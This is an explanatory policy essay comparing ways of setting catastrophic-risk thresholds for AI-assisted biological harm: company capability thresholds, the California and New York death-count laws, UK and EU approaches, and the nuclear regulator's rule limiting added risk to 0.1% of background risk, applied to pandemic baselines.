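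A threshold also applies to what a model can do, but the risk depends on who can use it. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Because both have the same underlying ability, a capability test alone cannot show how much risk each release adds.

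Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as reaching the lower threshold, but judged that it had not crossed the upper one. The company based that judgement largely on the opinions of a few experts, and reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The fixed comparison with 2023 gives some protection against gradual gains, because they add up until a model crosses the threshold. It gives no warning of a sudden jump, which testers would have to detect in the new model itself.

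## Thresholds set by governments: fixed death counts and shares of the background risk

Company thresholds mostly describe what an AI model can do, without giving a number of deaths, but some government thresholds are numerical. California and New York count the people killed or badly hurt in a single incident. US nuclear regulators limit the risk of death from a reactor to a small share of the risk that people already face. Calculating such a share requires a baseline, while a fixed count seems to need no data about natural disease.

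### Fifty people in one incident

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). For incidents involving biological weapons, the model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing the weapon. An earlier version set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly.

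The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same numbers. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says enforcement will start in January 2027.

Neither state bans a model whose risk exceeds the threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own plan but not for failing to meet a limit shared by all companies. The number 50 therefore determines which risks a developer has to assess but doesn't limit how much risk it may impose.

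### A British scale, European tiers and a federal proposal

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) uses a scale of five levels to rank emergencies by likelihood and impact, and deaths are one measure of impact. "Moderate" covers up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In an earlier edition, "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths, and both pandemics and large biological attacks were at that level, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Under that threshold, an attack that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as a pandemic that killed half a million. The scores focus on harm within the UK, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, so they leave out most of the deaths in a worldwide epidemic.

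The likelihood scores are easy to misread because they cover different periods. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a 5–25% chance of a catastrophic pandemic over five years, but it assesses deliberate attacks over two years. A score of 5–25% therefore means about 1–6% a year for a pandemic and 3–13% a year for an attack.

The European Union sets no death-count threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the EU's AI Act as requiring safety measures proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, define their own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They can therefore choose their own baseline, much as they do in their own policies.

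In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for US federal rules that refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends a definition in line with California's. It sets no death count of its own. One option would let an agency act against a developer whose models pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but the proposal doesn't specify what probability would be significant.

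### Where natural disease comes back

A fixed count avoids several of the problems described earlier. A release that kills 51 people exceeds California's threshold whether malaria kills 261,000 people a year or 1.26 million. A low count also avoids most disputes about the size of epidemics. Estimates of deaths from the 2009 influenza pandemic fall on both sides of 100,000, but even the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths is hundreds of times the state threshold.

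Natural disease also makes it harder to show that deaths came from a release. In a large state's weekly death total, 51 extra deaths would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, like the 50 extra cases of a common disease in the earlier example. Investigators would need an unusual strain, a cluster of cases or a confession to link them to a release.

The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk would have passed a threshold of 50 by any of the reported death tolls, which range from the 64 given by Soviet officials to the roughly 105 described by witnesses. Whether it passed California's earlier threshold of 100 would have depended on the source, because officials reported only 96 cases, including survivors. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years, and deaths from an outbreak classified as natural are not counted as deaths from weapons.

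The same difficulty affects the deadlines for reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Investigators took about a year to learn that the 1984 salmonella outbreak in Oregon was deliberate. If an AI system had helped the attackers, its developer might have had nothing to report until then. The New York law also leaves developers free to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, so a developer could claim that an outbreak was natural.

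Even when an attack is certain, someone still has to show that AI contributed to it. Koessler and colleagues describe the usual legal test as whether the harm would have happened without the model. The answer depends on the attacker's chance of success without AI. If AI raised that chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, four out of five successful attacks would have failed without it. If AI raised the chance from 1% to 2%, only half would have failed. The state laws require a "material" contribution, which may be easier to prove, but a court would probably still want to know what the attacker could have done without AI.

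California and New York also use a baseline that leaves out foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that power chatbots. They exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website, but not a rival's chatbot, to argue that a risk should be excluded. The exclusion could grow if people post AI-written instructions on public websites.

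Likelihood is again the most uncertain part of the estimate, because the laws set no probability at which a risk becomes "material". In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths is 1.05% with the new AI system, and only one release in five grows that large, which implies about a 5% yearly chance of a release. Some of the smaller outbreaks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so the yearly chance of an incident that passes the state threshold is somewhere between 1% and 5%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how often outbreaks die out early, and most of the evidence on that comes from natural disease.

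A death count per incident also differs from expected deaths per year. If an AI system contributed to 100 separate attacks a year, each killing 40 people and seriously injuring nobody else, the attacks would kill 4,000 people a year, but none would meet the threshold. Anterola and colleagues faced the same mismatch when they compared yearly cybercrime damage with California's $1 billion threshold. They treated the figure as a rough guide to scale because the law applies it to a single incident.

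### One-thousandth of the existing risk

Nuclear regulators had to decide how much risk was acceptable before there had been enough serious accidents to measure it. For years they relied on cautious designs and engineering judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that no method existed for calculating the overall risk of a US reactor until a 1975 study. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the regulator to state its safety aims more clearly.

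An advisory committee proposed trial limits for nuclear power in 1980, comparing it with other risks in people's lives and with coal, the main alternative. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee suggested that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and ideally fewer than two.

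The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its final goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer. The commission reasoned that a reactor should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The goals were not binding regulations, but they influenced later decisions about which safety improvements to require.

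At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year. The limit was therefore about 5 in 10 million a year, or one expected death every 200 years among 10,000 people living near a plant. The rule compares the risks of accidental death and cancer each with its own background rate, and it protects the people most exposed, not just the country as a whole.

### The nuclear rule applied to pandemics

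No government has adopted the 0.1% rule for AI. The next table applies it to several baselines and compares the results with the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's main AI scenario.

| Baseline | Deaths a year | Limit at 0.1% | 12,000 deaths compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by individuals and small groups without the new AI system (Righetti) | 2,000 | 2 | 6,000 times |
| Natural pandemics (Glennerster and colleagues) | 240,000 | 240 | 50 times |
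| Influenza pandemics (Fan and colleagues) | 720,000 | 720 | 17 times |
| Natural respiratory pandemics (Madhav and colleagues) | 2.5 million | 2,500 | 5 times |
| All infectious disease in 2023 | 8.17 million | 8,170 | 1.5 times |
| Deaths from all causes in 2023 | 60 million | 60,000 | 0.2 times |

The scenario exceeds the limit on all three pandemic baselines, even though they differ tenfold. It stays within the limit only when the baseline includes deaths from all causes. The nuclear goals suggest comparing similar kinds of harm, which favours a pandemic baseline over one that includes all deaths, but they don't establish whether an attack should count as a pandemic or as a violent crime.

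The comparison is too favourable to the AI system in one respect, because the pandemic figures are long-run averages while the 12,000 comes from medians. The corresponding average rose by about 60,000 deaths a year, which is 83 times the limit based on Fan and colleagues' figure and 24 times the limit based on Madhav and colleagues'.

The evidence about AI can change the answer as much as the baseline does. Applying the novice trial's central result to Righetti's model gave only about 250 extra deaths a year, which is well below the limits of 720 and 2,500 and about equal to the limit of 240. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so this lower figure is not a safe estimate for current models.

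If an analyst assumes that a deliberate epidemic would kill as many people as a natural one, the death toll cancels out:

*added deaths ÷ natural deaths = (added chance × toll) ÷ (natural chance × toll) = added chance ÷ natural chance*

Fan and colleagues put the yearly chance of a severe influenza pandemic at 1.6%. Under the 0.1% rule, AI could then add at most 0.0016 percentage points, or about one extra pandemic every 60,000 years. Righetti's increase of 0.9 points is about 560 times that limit, compared with 17 times in the table. The multiple is higher here because Righetti assumes far milder epidemics than the severe pandemics that Fan and colleagues model. Anyone who bases a generous limit on a large natural death toll has to explain why an attack would be so much less deadly than the natural pandemics behind that toll.

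When the death toll cancels out of the comparison, more accurate death counts don't change the result, but reclassifying past outbreaks does. With the rates calculated earlier, moving COVID-19 from the natural list to the human-caused one cuts the estimated yearly chance of a natural pandemic with at least 10 million deaths from 2.3% to 1.4%. That change alone would lower the amount of risk AI could add without crossing the threshold by about 40%.

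The risks allowed for individual AI systems also add up. Most people live near one nuclear plant at most, but an attack using any company's AI model could affect everyone. If ten systems each added the full 0.1%, the total would be 1%. Koessler and colleagues describe how US space regulators, facing a similar problem, replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for the whole industry, but would then have to divide it among companies whose models overlap.

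### The case for natural disease as a yardstick

Measuring different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, helps governments treat similar harms consistently. Koessler and colleagues argue that this lets companies and regulators spend safety money where it does the most good. Without common units, officials might spend heavily on a frightening but tiny risk while neglecting a larger one.

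This is a good argument for measuring AI harm and natural disease in the same units, but a weaker one for setting the limit as a share of natural deaths. Suppose spending $1 billion on AI safeguards would prevent 1,000 deaths, and spending it on disease surveillance would prevent 500. The safeguards would be the better use of the money whether natural disease kills 8 million people a year or 80 million.

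There is also some evidence that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The engineer Chauncey Starr suggested this in a 1969 article in *Science* that compared the benefits of various activities with their death rates. A limit of one-thousandth of a familiar risk is also easier to understand than a probability with many zeros, and it gives regulators something to check a company's judgement against.

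### The case against it

Starr's article also raises one of the best-known objections. He estimated that people accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as high as the involuntary risks they tolerate for the same benefit. The figure is doubtful, because people may put up with a risk through ignorance or lack of choice, but the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is reasonable regardless. People who never use an AI system could still die in an epidemic that it helped to cause, and the company that released it would have profited from the risk. The 8 million deaths that infections cause anyway would not justify these additional ones.

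Later research found that expected deaths explain only part of how people judge risk. In studies summarised by the psychologist Paul Slovic in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements followed yearly deaths fairly closely, but other people gave more weight to whether a risk was involuntary, hard to control or potentially catastrophic. An AI-assisted epidemic would have all three features. Public fear does not prove that a risk is large, but people can know the expected deaths and still object to being exposed without consent.

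The size of a single disaster may matter too. The nuclear advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents that killed many people, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents with one death each still count as 1,000. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would count as about 48 million deaths. The 1986 goals use ordinary averages without this weight. Slovic and two colleagues argued in 1984 against any formula based only on the number of deaths, because even a small accident can do great harm if it suggests that a technology is out of control. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, changed the whole industry although it killed nobody at the time.

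A limit tied to the natural baseline also moves in the wrong direction. If cuts to health programmes doubled average pandemic deaths from 720,000 to 1.44 million a year, the limit would rise from 720 to 1,440. If vaccines developed with AI's help instead halved the 720,000 deaths, the limit would fall to 360. The nuclear goals have the same weakness. Americans now die in accidents at a much higher rate than in 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, so the goals, read literally, would allow more dangerous reactors. A regulator can avoid this by calculating the limit once and keeping it at that number.

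Koessler and colleagues reject purely relative limits for the related reason that the same percentage rise means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. They want added risk stated in absolute terms. The limits in the table above show the same problem, ranging from 2 to 60,000 deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk once a limit applies. If the limit is a share of background risk, a company could gain just as much by choosing a high estimate of natural deaths.

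### Limits that combine a count with a probability

Regulators in other industries often set a maximum yearly probability for an event that kills a given number of people. Such a limit needs no natural baseline, and it includes a probability, which California's definition leaves out. Koessler and colleagues report that UK rules for transporting dangerous substances treated the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people by about 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 times the UK's upper limit for 1,000 deaths.

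The choice of number is still hard to defend. A Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times as strict, with an upper limit of 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs with benefits. AI may bring larger benefits than a chemical shipment or a tunnel, which could justify a looser limit, but it also exposes far more people to risk.

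Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise against letting any such limit decide a release by itself. They would use it to help choose capability thresholds, which companies can test more easily, and as one of several considerations in the final decision. Exceeding the limit could trigger further tests or a report to the regulator instead of an automatic ban. They want companies to start experimenting with limits now, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them, since the people who bear the risk have little say in a company's policy.
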